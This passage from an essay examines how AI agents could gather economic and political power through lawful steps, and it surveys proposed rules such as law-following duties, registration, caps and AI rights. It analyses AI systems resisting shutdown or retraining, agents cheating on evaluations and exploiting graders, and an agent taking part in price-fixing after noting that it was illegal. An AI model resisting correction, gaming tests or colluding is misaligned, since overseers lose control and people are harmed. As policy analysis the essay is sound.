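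The doctrine does not protect a "sham", in which a company uses an official procedure to hurt a rival without caring about the outcome. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the Court let a case proceed against large trucking companies accused of opposing their rivals' licence applications with or without grounds. Such a campaign is expensive when human lawyers run it, but an AI agent could object to every permit a rival requested at almost no cost.

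The agent might even stay within the law. Under a 1993 decision, a lawsuit loses its protection from antitrust liability only if no reasonable person could expect to win it and the company meant to hurt a competitor through the litigation process itself. An agent could file a thousand objections that each had some merit and still run up legal fees that a small dealer couldn't afford. Even if the objections were baseless, a court would have to find an improper purpose when no human had decided to file them.

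### Should antitrust count political power?

Brandeis would have used the law against large companies even when they were efficient. He complained in *Liggett* that a few hundred people dominated corporations holding about a quarter of the nation's wealth. Judge Hand similarly wrote in the Alcoa case that Congress considered great industrial consolidations "inherently undesirable, regardless of their economic results".

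Robert Pitofsky, a law professor who later chaired the FTC, defended a moderate version in *The Political Content of Antitrust* (1979). He called it "bad history, bad policy, and bad law" to leave political values out of antitrust law. He feared that very concentrated industries would put antidemocratic pressure on government, that a few executives would control too much of other people's lives, and that the state would eventually have to take control of a handful of giant companies. But he did not want courts to protect inefficient shopkeepers from competition.

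Robert Bork, then a professor at Yale, took the opposite position in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). He argued that Congress had meant the Sherman Act to protect consumer welfare and that judges should pursue no other goal. He thought a judge could ask whether a merger would raise prices or reduce output, but had no principled way to decide how much more people should pay for bread in exchange for a little more democracy. Bork also counted companies' efficiency gains as consumer welfare, though some consumers would not consider those gains part of their own welfare. The Supreme Court adopted the phrase "consumer welfare" in 1979, and American courts have since judged conduct mainly by its effects on prices, output, quality and innovation.

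Martenet, in *Separation of Powers and Antitrust*, notes that antitrust had a political purpose in several countries, and asks whether the power of digital platforms calls for reviving that purpose. He also quotes Milton Friedman's point that economic power can check political power. A government that could break up any company for being too influential could use that power against a hostile newspaper. The president also has more control over the FTC now than when Pitofsky was writing.

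Bork was right that judges would struggle to weigh political power case by case. His argument is much weaker against a fixed rule set by the legislature, such as the separation of banks from other businesses, because a court applying the rule only has to count shares. But American law has no fixed rule for an AI agent that takes over one market after another, and such an agent would pass Bork's test as long as it kept cutting prices.

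### Losing influence through lawful steps

Caps and separations are aimed at somebody who is gaining power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if no person or AI system set out to take it. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve human wants fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need their work.
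3. If the systems need less human work and thought, people will have less influence of both kinds.
4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Power in one system can buy power in another, so a failure in the economy can spread to politics and culture.
6. If all the systems drift in the same direction, people may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

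The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Wages and other pay make up about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies therefore need people both as workers and as customers. States need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which can more easily ignore its citizens.

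Each step could be lawful and sensible. A company that requires human approval loses business to one that does not, and a ministry that keeps its human staff costs more than one that replaces them. The obvious remedies may move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people rely on the state for money while the state no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets and requiring human oversight, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. A country that adopted them might fall behind one that did not, much as New York lost companies to New Jersey.

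The third premise is open to doubt, because votes and established institutions may protect people who have little economic leverage. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most rich democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained democratic. Neither example is decisive, because pensioners live among younger people whom the state still needs, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil.

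An online response, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, guesses that such scenarios are ten times less likely than a small group seizing extreme power or AI systems causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. It also asks why people could not deal with problems as they arose. Like the supporters of a handover to superintelligent AI, it argues that AI systems with the right goals might make better decisions than humans, and that this could give people more control over what happens. But an agent that faithfully serves a ministry may not be serving the citizens.

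Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives a sociologist's reasons to expect that they would. He complains that these scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the decline, as if societies would not resist. He expects AI to provoke large political movements and serious conflict, possibly before the most capable systems arrive. Recent events give him some support. Montana's voters banned corporate political spending by a wide margin, and a congressional committee is investigating Delaware's draft. But resistance can fail, and the fear of corporations that Brandeis described did not save the old charter limits.

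It matters whether people can take back the power they have handed over. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people can depend on AI without being disempowered. They would be permanently disempowered only if they lost meaningful influence and had no realistic way to restore it. They might still keep their formal authority. British monarchs still approve every Act of Parliament, but none has refused since 1708. However, monarchs lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so they are a better example of the end state than of a gradual, peaceful path to it.

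### The parts dealer's five stages together

Suppose the parts dealer has good lawyers and takes the lawful version of each step. The table shows the legal tests that would apply and their results.

| Stage | What the law examines | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the market | Exclusive contracts | Two of ten manufacturers, for one year |
| Rising prices | Contact between the dealers | None |
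| Subsidiaries and shares | Disclosure and the purpose of the companies | An 8% stake in a rival, reported on time, and 40 companies with ordinary business reasons |
| Election spending | Coordination with a candidate | None, and the dealer reported its advertisements |
| County purchasing | Who makes the final decision | An official who reads the bids |

Suppose a woman owns a garage in the county and buys most of her parts from the dealer. She could switch to the listed rival, but it charges about the same, and the dealer is one of its larger shareholders. If a faulty brake injures her mechanic, the subsidiary that sold the brake may have only $50,000. The dealer's advertisements helped her senator win. When she bids to repair the county's buses, the official who chooses the winner takes advice from the dealer's agent.

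Nobody has wronged her under any of these bodies of law. But the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose work Knoll compares with Walzer's, offers a test that covers her whole situation: free people can look others in the eye without fear or deference. If she keeps quiet about the dealer's prices because she cannot risk offending it, she fails the test, even if the dealer has never threatened her and never would.

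The separate laws also don't address how one stage pays for another. If the dealer sells $100 million of parts a year, a 5% price rise with unchanged sales and costs brings in the $5 million it spends on the election. Garage owners who voted for the other candidate have then helped pay for the winner's advertisements. The new senator may vote down a tariff on imported parts, which lowers the dealer's costs and leaves it more to spend on the next election. Antitrust law deals only with how the prices rose, and campaign finance law only with whether the dealer coordinated with the candidate.

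It may be just as hard to find anyone responsible. In *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) describe a problem that two of them call "functional innocence", in which responsibility disappears along a chain of individually defensible decisions. The dealer's directors approved a budget, the official followed a sound recommendation and the rivals set their own prices. None of them decided to give one company so much influence over the county's garages.

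The stages could be harder to undo together than separately. The county can cancel its contract, but the only other company able to supply its buses may be the rival in which the dealer owns shares. Garages can move to that rival, but they will save nothing while its prices follow the dealer's. Voters can remove the senator in six years.

A company run by humans could take the same five steps, and large ones have taken most of them. Lawful acts do not automatically become illegitimate when added together, and the dealer's advertisements would be little threat to a garage owner with several independent suppliers or to a county that buys elsewhere. But the dealer needs only the agent, while a human company would need buyers, lawyers, lobbyists and a team at the county office, some of whom would notice what the others were doing. The Justice Department could obtain the supply contracts, the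 Securities and Exchange Commission would have the share reports, the FEC would have the advertising reports and the county would have the bids. The agent's logs might be the only record that covered all five steps, and no regulator would have a reason to request the complete logs.

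## Rules proposed for AI agents

Even a regulator who read the parts dealer's complete logs and saw all five stages together would find nothing to prosecute in the lawful version of the story. Scholars and legislators have proposed several kinds of rules for AI agents that would close different gaps in existing law.

| Kind of rule | What it requires | Who enforces it | Gap it would close |
|---|---|---|---|
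| Duties on the agent | The agent refuses to break the law, whatever its deployer says | Courts, and regulators who test agents before use | No human intended the act, or the government is immune from lawsuits |
| Permission and traceability | Registration, identifiers, logs, insurance and human approval of large deals | Regulators, insurers and the companies that agents deal with | Nobody can find the person responsible, or that person cannot pay |
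| Limits | Caps on assets or copies, and no political spending or public office | Regulators, who mainly have to count | The agent's power is growing but nobody has done anything wrong |
| Rights for AI systems | Courts enforce AI systems' contracts and protect their property | Courts, including in cases that AI systems bring | An AI system has nothing to lose by breaking the law |

### Agents that refuse to break the law

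*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build agents that refuse illegal acts even when the deployer orders them and nobody would find out. The paper's concern is the "AI henchman", an agent that serves its deployer faithfully and may break the law whenever doing so helps the deployer. Such an agent might obey most laws, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but only to spare its deployer trouble. According to the paper, the case for law-following agents is strongest in government, because legal immunities block many lawsuits against the state and the threat of prison does not deter software.

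O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents "legal actors". The law would treat an agent's acts as its own and impose duties on it, without giving it any rights. The law already grants rights to people who have almost no duties, such as a baby who owns a house. Duties without rights are rarer, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the obvious precedent is slavery, which they reject as a model. They base their case for duties on whether something can understand a rule and change its behaviour. If a knife could tell that its owner was about to stab someone and could retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so.

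Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a more ordinary precedent in Spanish law, which gives some entities duties without making them full legal persons. An inheritance that no heir has yet accepted, for example, can owe tax. Unlike an inheritance, an AI agent has no money to pay with, so its duty would have to be enforced through the people responsible for it.

Even so, the duty would fill a gap in employer liability, which depends on the employee having done something wrong. If the agent had duties and broke one, a court could hold the deployer responsible.

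O'Keefe and colleagues suggest other ways to enforce the duty. A legislature could forbid people to knowingly possess an agent that is not law-following. A court could let a customer cancel a contract that such an agent had tricked her into signing. Chip makers could design chips that run only certified agents. Agents would also have to pass a test before a government agency could use them, a requirement similar to the proposed certificates for pricing agents. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the same demand. Parts of the idea are already law. Kolt notes that California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models refer to the risk of a model doing what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

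### When the law is unclear

An agent has to decide what a law means before it can obey it. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule than to rely on its own reading. An eccentric reading would do far more damage if thousands of copies of the agent acted on it than if one stubborn official did. Federal judges already make such predictions when they apply state law on a point that the state's highest court has not settled. The agent would have to ignore improper reasons for expecting to win, such as a judge who takes bribes, evidence that it could hide or a pardon from the president.

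Prediction works poorly for questions that rarely reach a court, which include many about the president's powers. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an agent in a federal department should accept the president's own interpretation of the law. An agent that must accept it offers little protection against a president who interprets the law to suit himself, but one that can reject it could overrule an elected president. They also worry that a single trial judge's ruling might change how every agent in the country behaves, and suggest sending such disputes to a panel of randomly chosen judges.

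Perfect obedience to the law would not always be welcome either. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, warn that rules which regulators seldom enforce, such as parts of European data protection law, could become much more restrictive if software applied them every time. An agent might also break discrimination law in choosing whom to refuse. If it had learned that men commit more violent crime, it might refuse a man's request but grant the same request from a woman.

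The proposal does much less about power that an agent gains lawfully. A law-following agent at the parts dealer would not have emailed minimum prices to rivals or planned its advertisements with the senator's campaign. It would still have won 70% of the market, matched its rivals' prices, bought the 8% stake and advised the county.

The agent might even gain more power than a cautious human would. Suppose it may sign exclusive contracts as long as it sees less than a 10% chance of losing in court. It puts the chance at 2% if it signs two of the ten manufacturers, 8% for four and 15% for five, so it signs four. A manager with only a vague idea of the legal limit might have stopped at two. The agent could also lobby for a law that permitted five.

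### Registration and insurance

Even if an AI agent follows the law, people who deal with it need to be able to find out whose agent it is. EU law already addresses this problem for software that trades in financial markets. Since 2018, investment firms have had to record which algorithm made each trading decision and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. In 2017 the European Parliament called for a register of advanced robots and compulsory insurance for them, but neither became law.

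A register of AI agents would give each one an identifier tied to its deployer, much as an A-corp's certificate would tie a contract to the company and its owners. Banks and marketplaces could help enforce the rule by turning away agents without one. The register would also need to record changes of model, since an agent can keep its name when its model changes, as Luna did.

If the agent's identifier appeared on the parts dealer's share reports, election reports and contract with the county, an official could see that one agent was behind all three, which the existing filings do not reveal. That would give a regulator a reason to request the agent's logs. The logs would have to be stored where the agent could not alter them, and somebody would have to read them, which the Delaware draft does not require.

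Compulsory insurance deals with deployers who cannot pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a business might cause $10 million of harm with a batch of faulty brakes, and a safety check would cut the probability from 5% to 1%. If an insurer covers the full amount and can verify the check, the premium should fall from about $500,000 to $100,000. The owner would then pay up to $400,000 for the check, even after splitting the business into 40 companies that could not pay the damages themselves. If the insurer cannot verify the check, the premium is the same with or without it, so the owner has no reason to pay for it.

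In the similar field of cyberattacks, insurance does not seem to have made companies' security much better, according to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues. Insurers also usually refuse to cover deliberate wrongs, so a claim over an agent's fake invoices would again raise the question of whose intent counts. Insurance would not help a garage that merely has nowhere else to buy its parts, because the garage would have no claim to make.

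### Human approval above a threshold

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million. Brokers were already supposed to have automatic limits on what their software could trade, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

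A legislature could extend this idea by requiring a human to approve an AI agent's largest contracts and acquisitions. If the parts dealer's agent signs 5,000 contracts a year, no director can read them all. But if only contracts above $250,000 needed approval, and there were 50 of those, a director would have about one a week, which is few enough to read properly.

The agent could stay below the threshold by dividing a $1 million contract into five contracts of $200,000. Rules against splitting often depend on intent. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler bought cashier's cheques for just under $10,000 each at several banks to avoid the reports that banks must file on larger cash transactions. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved that he knew the splitting was illegal. Congress changed the law later that year. A simpler rule for AI agents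 would apply the threshold to the total value of all contracts with one supplier over a year, regardless of why the agent divided them.

A dollar threshold would also miss some of the most important contracts. A promise to sell to no other dealer may cost very little, so the rule should cover every exclusive contract, every purchase of a rival's shares and every new subsidiary, whatever the price.

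### Caps on assets and copies

Even if a director carefully read and approved all 50 contracts, the dealer could still take over the market. Only a limit would prevent that. A cap on assets would face the same problems as the caps in old company charters, which companies escaped by moving to another state. A cap on copies is a newer idea, and the case for it rests partly on economic theory.

Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines are defective and multiply faster than the others, and buyers cannot reliably tell which ones they are. In every stable outcome, the defective machines spread until the whole economy consists of machines making machines and people consume nothing. This is an extreme result from a simple model, but it suggests that a cap should apply to all copying, since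 the problem arises because nobody can reliably identify the defective machines.

Suppose a country lets each deployer run at most 100 copies of an agent at once. If each copy can answer 50 garages an hour, the parts dealer can answer 5,000 an hour. The table lists some ways around the cap.

| What the dealer does | Copies working for it | Garages answered per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the cap | 100 | 5,000 |
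| Gives each of its 40 subsidiaries 100 copies as well | 4,100 | 205,000 |
| Runs its 100 copies ten times as fast | 100 | 50,000 |
| Also hires a company abroad that runs 2,000 copies | 2,100 | 105,000 |

A legislature could stop the first trick by counting all companies under common control as one deployer, and the second by capping computing power instead of copies. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI chips are easier to regulate than the other things AI developers need, because they are easy to detect and count and come from a concentrated supply chain.

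The company abroad is harder to deal with because the cap would have to cover any service sold to garages in the country, wherever the computers were. Montana's initiative similarly covers companies from other states that spend on Montana's politics. A cap on computing power would also need to be lowered repeatedly as better software got more work out of the same chips, whereas Michigan had to keep raising its cap on capital. The cap would make some garages wait longer for a quote.

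### Bars on politics and public office

A legislature could bar agents from certain activities instead of limiting their size. A state could deny AI-managed companies the power to spend on elections. It could also adapt the federal rule against government contractors giving money to candidates, and bar any agent that helps award public contracts from handling election spending for anyone. Under this second rule, the parts dealer's agent could not have worked on both the senator's election and the county's contracts.

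A ban on AI agents holding public office is easy to write but would achieve little by itself, because a human can hold the office and let an AI make the decisions. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister for public procurement. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running it, so a human kept the legal power. A year earlier Victor Miller had run for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot make his decisions. He lost badly, but as a human candidate he could lawfully have taken office. An effective ban would have to stop officials from handing over their decisions to AI, and somebody would then have to judge whether an official who signed a decision had really supervised the AI.

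### Rights as a reason to cooperate

Duties, permits and caps restrain AI agents from outside, whereas Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would give AI systems something to lose. They consider future systems that are about as capable as humans and have somewhat different goals. The owner of such a system would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system would have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma in which "attack" covers anything from retraining an AI system to overthrowing humanity.

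| | AI systems attack | AI systems do not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| Humans do not attack | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI system each score more by attacking the other, so both end up with 1,000, although both could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Legal penalties would change little, because a system that already expects people to switch it off has nothing more to lose. A right not to be switched off would not work either, because people would gain by withdrawing it and the system would know that.

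Contracts change the calculation because they benefit both sides. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and courts make it unprofitable to cheat. A successful attack is worth 5,000 but ends all future trade, so 1,667 trades, which bring each side 5,001, are worth more than an attack. The AI system would also need the right to own property and to sue people who damaged it or its property, because otherwise anyone could take what it had earned.

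This calculation values a trade in ten years' time as much as one today. If each trade is instead worth only a fraction δ of the one before, all the trades together are worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. This requires valuing gains a year away at about 11% of today's or more if there are ten trades a day, and at over 99% if there is one a month. Below these levels, no number of trades is enough, so Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they write that discounting later gains would in general simply mean that more trades were needed. Their argument therefore works best for AI systems that trade constantly, as many probably would.

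Even then, peace is only one of two stable outcomes, because a side that expects an attack is still better off attacking. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before AI systems become dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate. They admit that today's systems sometimes make foolish bargains. Luna, for example, ordered too many candles and might gain little from contract rights.

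People must also have something to sell. Suppose an AI system can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs. It could repair a server in an hour, while a person would need ten hours at $20 an hour. The system comes out $800 ahead if it hires the person for $200, even though it is ten times faster at the repair. Salib and Goldstein concede that this argument could fail if AI systems were short of something that people need to survive, such as energy.

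### Unlimited accumulation

These rights don't limit how much an AI system may own. It could keep reinvesting what it earned, buy weapons or political influence, and eventually become strong enough to attack without much risk. Salib and Goldstein also think that millions of copies with the same goals may amount to a single decision-maker, which would then control everything the copies earned.

They reply that strength alone would not make an attack worthwhile. The system would have to be so strong that a war cost it almost nothing and trade with people brought it almost nothing. They also argue that without rights, a moderately powerful system would attack anyway, so at worst the rights postpone the conflict. They accept that a later conflict could be more destructive, and would attach duties to the rights to prevent one:

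- AI systems could not improve their own abilities without human oversight.
- They could not invest in weapons or political influence.
- They might have to log how they used their computing power and give regulators copies of their models.

Penalties would depend on how far a breach helped the system to gain power, because it might not have harmed anyone yet.

The reply addresses the fear of war better than the fear of unlimited wealth. If an AI system peacefully came to own a third of the economy, this would be a success under the model, since both sides would be richer. But millions of people might then depend on the system for work or credit, as the garage owner depends on the parts dealer. The ban on buying political influence would help, but officials would have to enforce it against the richest entity in the country. Salib and Goldstein's scheme would be safer with a cap on what AI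 systems may own, although too low a cap would leave the systems little to gain from trade.

Their claim that duties are useless without rights assumes that AI systems obey only out of self-interest. O'Keefe and colleagues instead rely on developers being able to train AI systems to obey.

### Whether agents keep to rules

Government testers have found AI agents cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute did not prompt any model to cheat. It used another language model to read the full record of each run, and it treats the resulting rates as minimums because that monitor may have missed some cases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own records and found agents that had used leaked solutions or exploited weaknesses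 in the grading. Training therefore does not yet make agents reliably follow the rules of their tasks.

Cheating on a test is different from breaking the law. Using a leaked answer is usually not a crime, and an agent can break the law while following every instruction. For example, if a deployer tells its agent to sell brake pads for at least $20, the agent follows that instruction when it agrees with a rival's agent that both will charge $25, but the agreement is illegal price fixing.

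Test scores are also weak evidence of compliance with laws that depend on facts outside the agent's records. Nobody can tell whether an exclusive contract is unlawful without knowing how many other suppliers the dealer has signed. A monitor that checked the parts dealer's contracts one at a time might pass all eight.

An AI agent that knows the law may not obey it. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues notes that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, and that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, Claude Opus 5 pointed out that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, then later took part in it.

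Models can also write sensible laws. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models act out 40 conventions to draft a constitution for a community of AI agents. One of the 627 clauses forbids any attempt to "consolidate processing power into a single, monolithic entity", which is close to antitrust law. Most of the clauses similarly recombine ideas from human law. The experiment covered only drafting limits on power, which is much easier than accepting them.

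A better test of legal compliance would give an agent a profitable opportunity to break a law that nobody had mentioned to it, in a case where lawyers agree that the act is illegal. Some cases should involve acts that are illegal only because of what the agent has already done, such as signing an eighth exclusive contract when the first was lawful.
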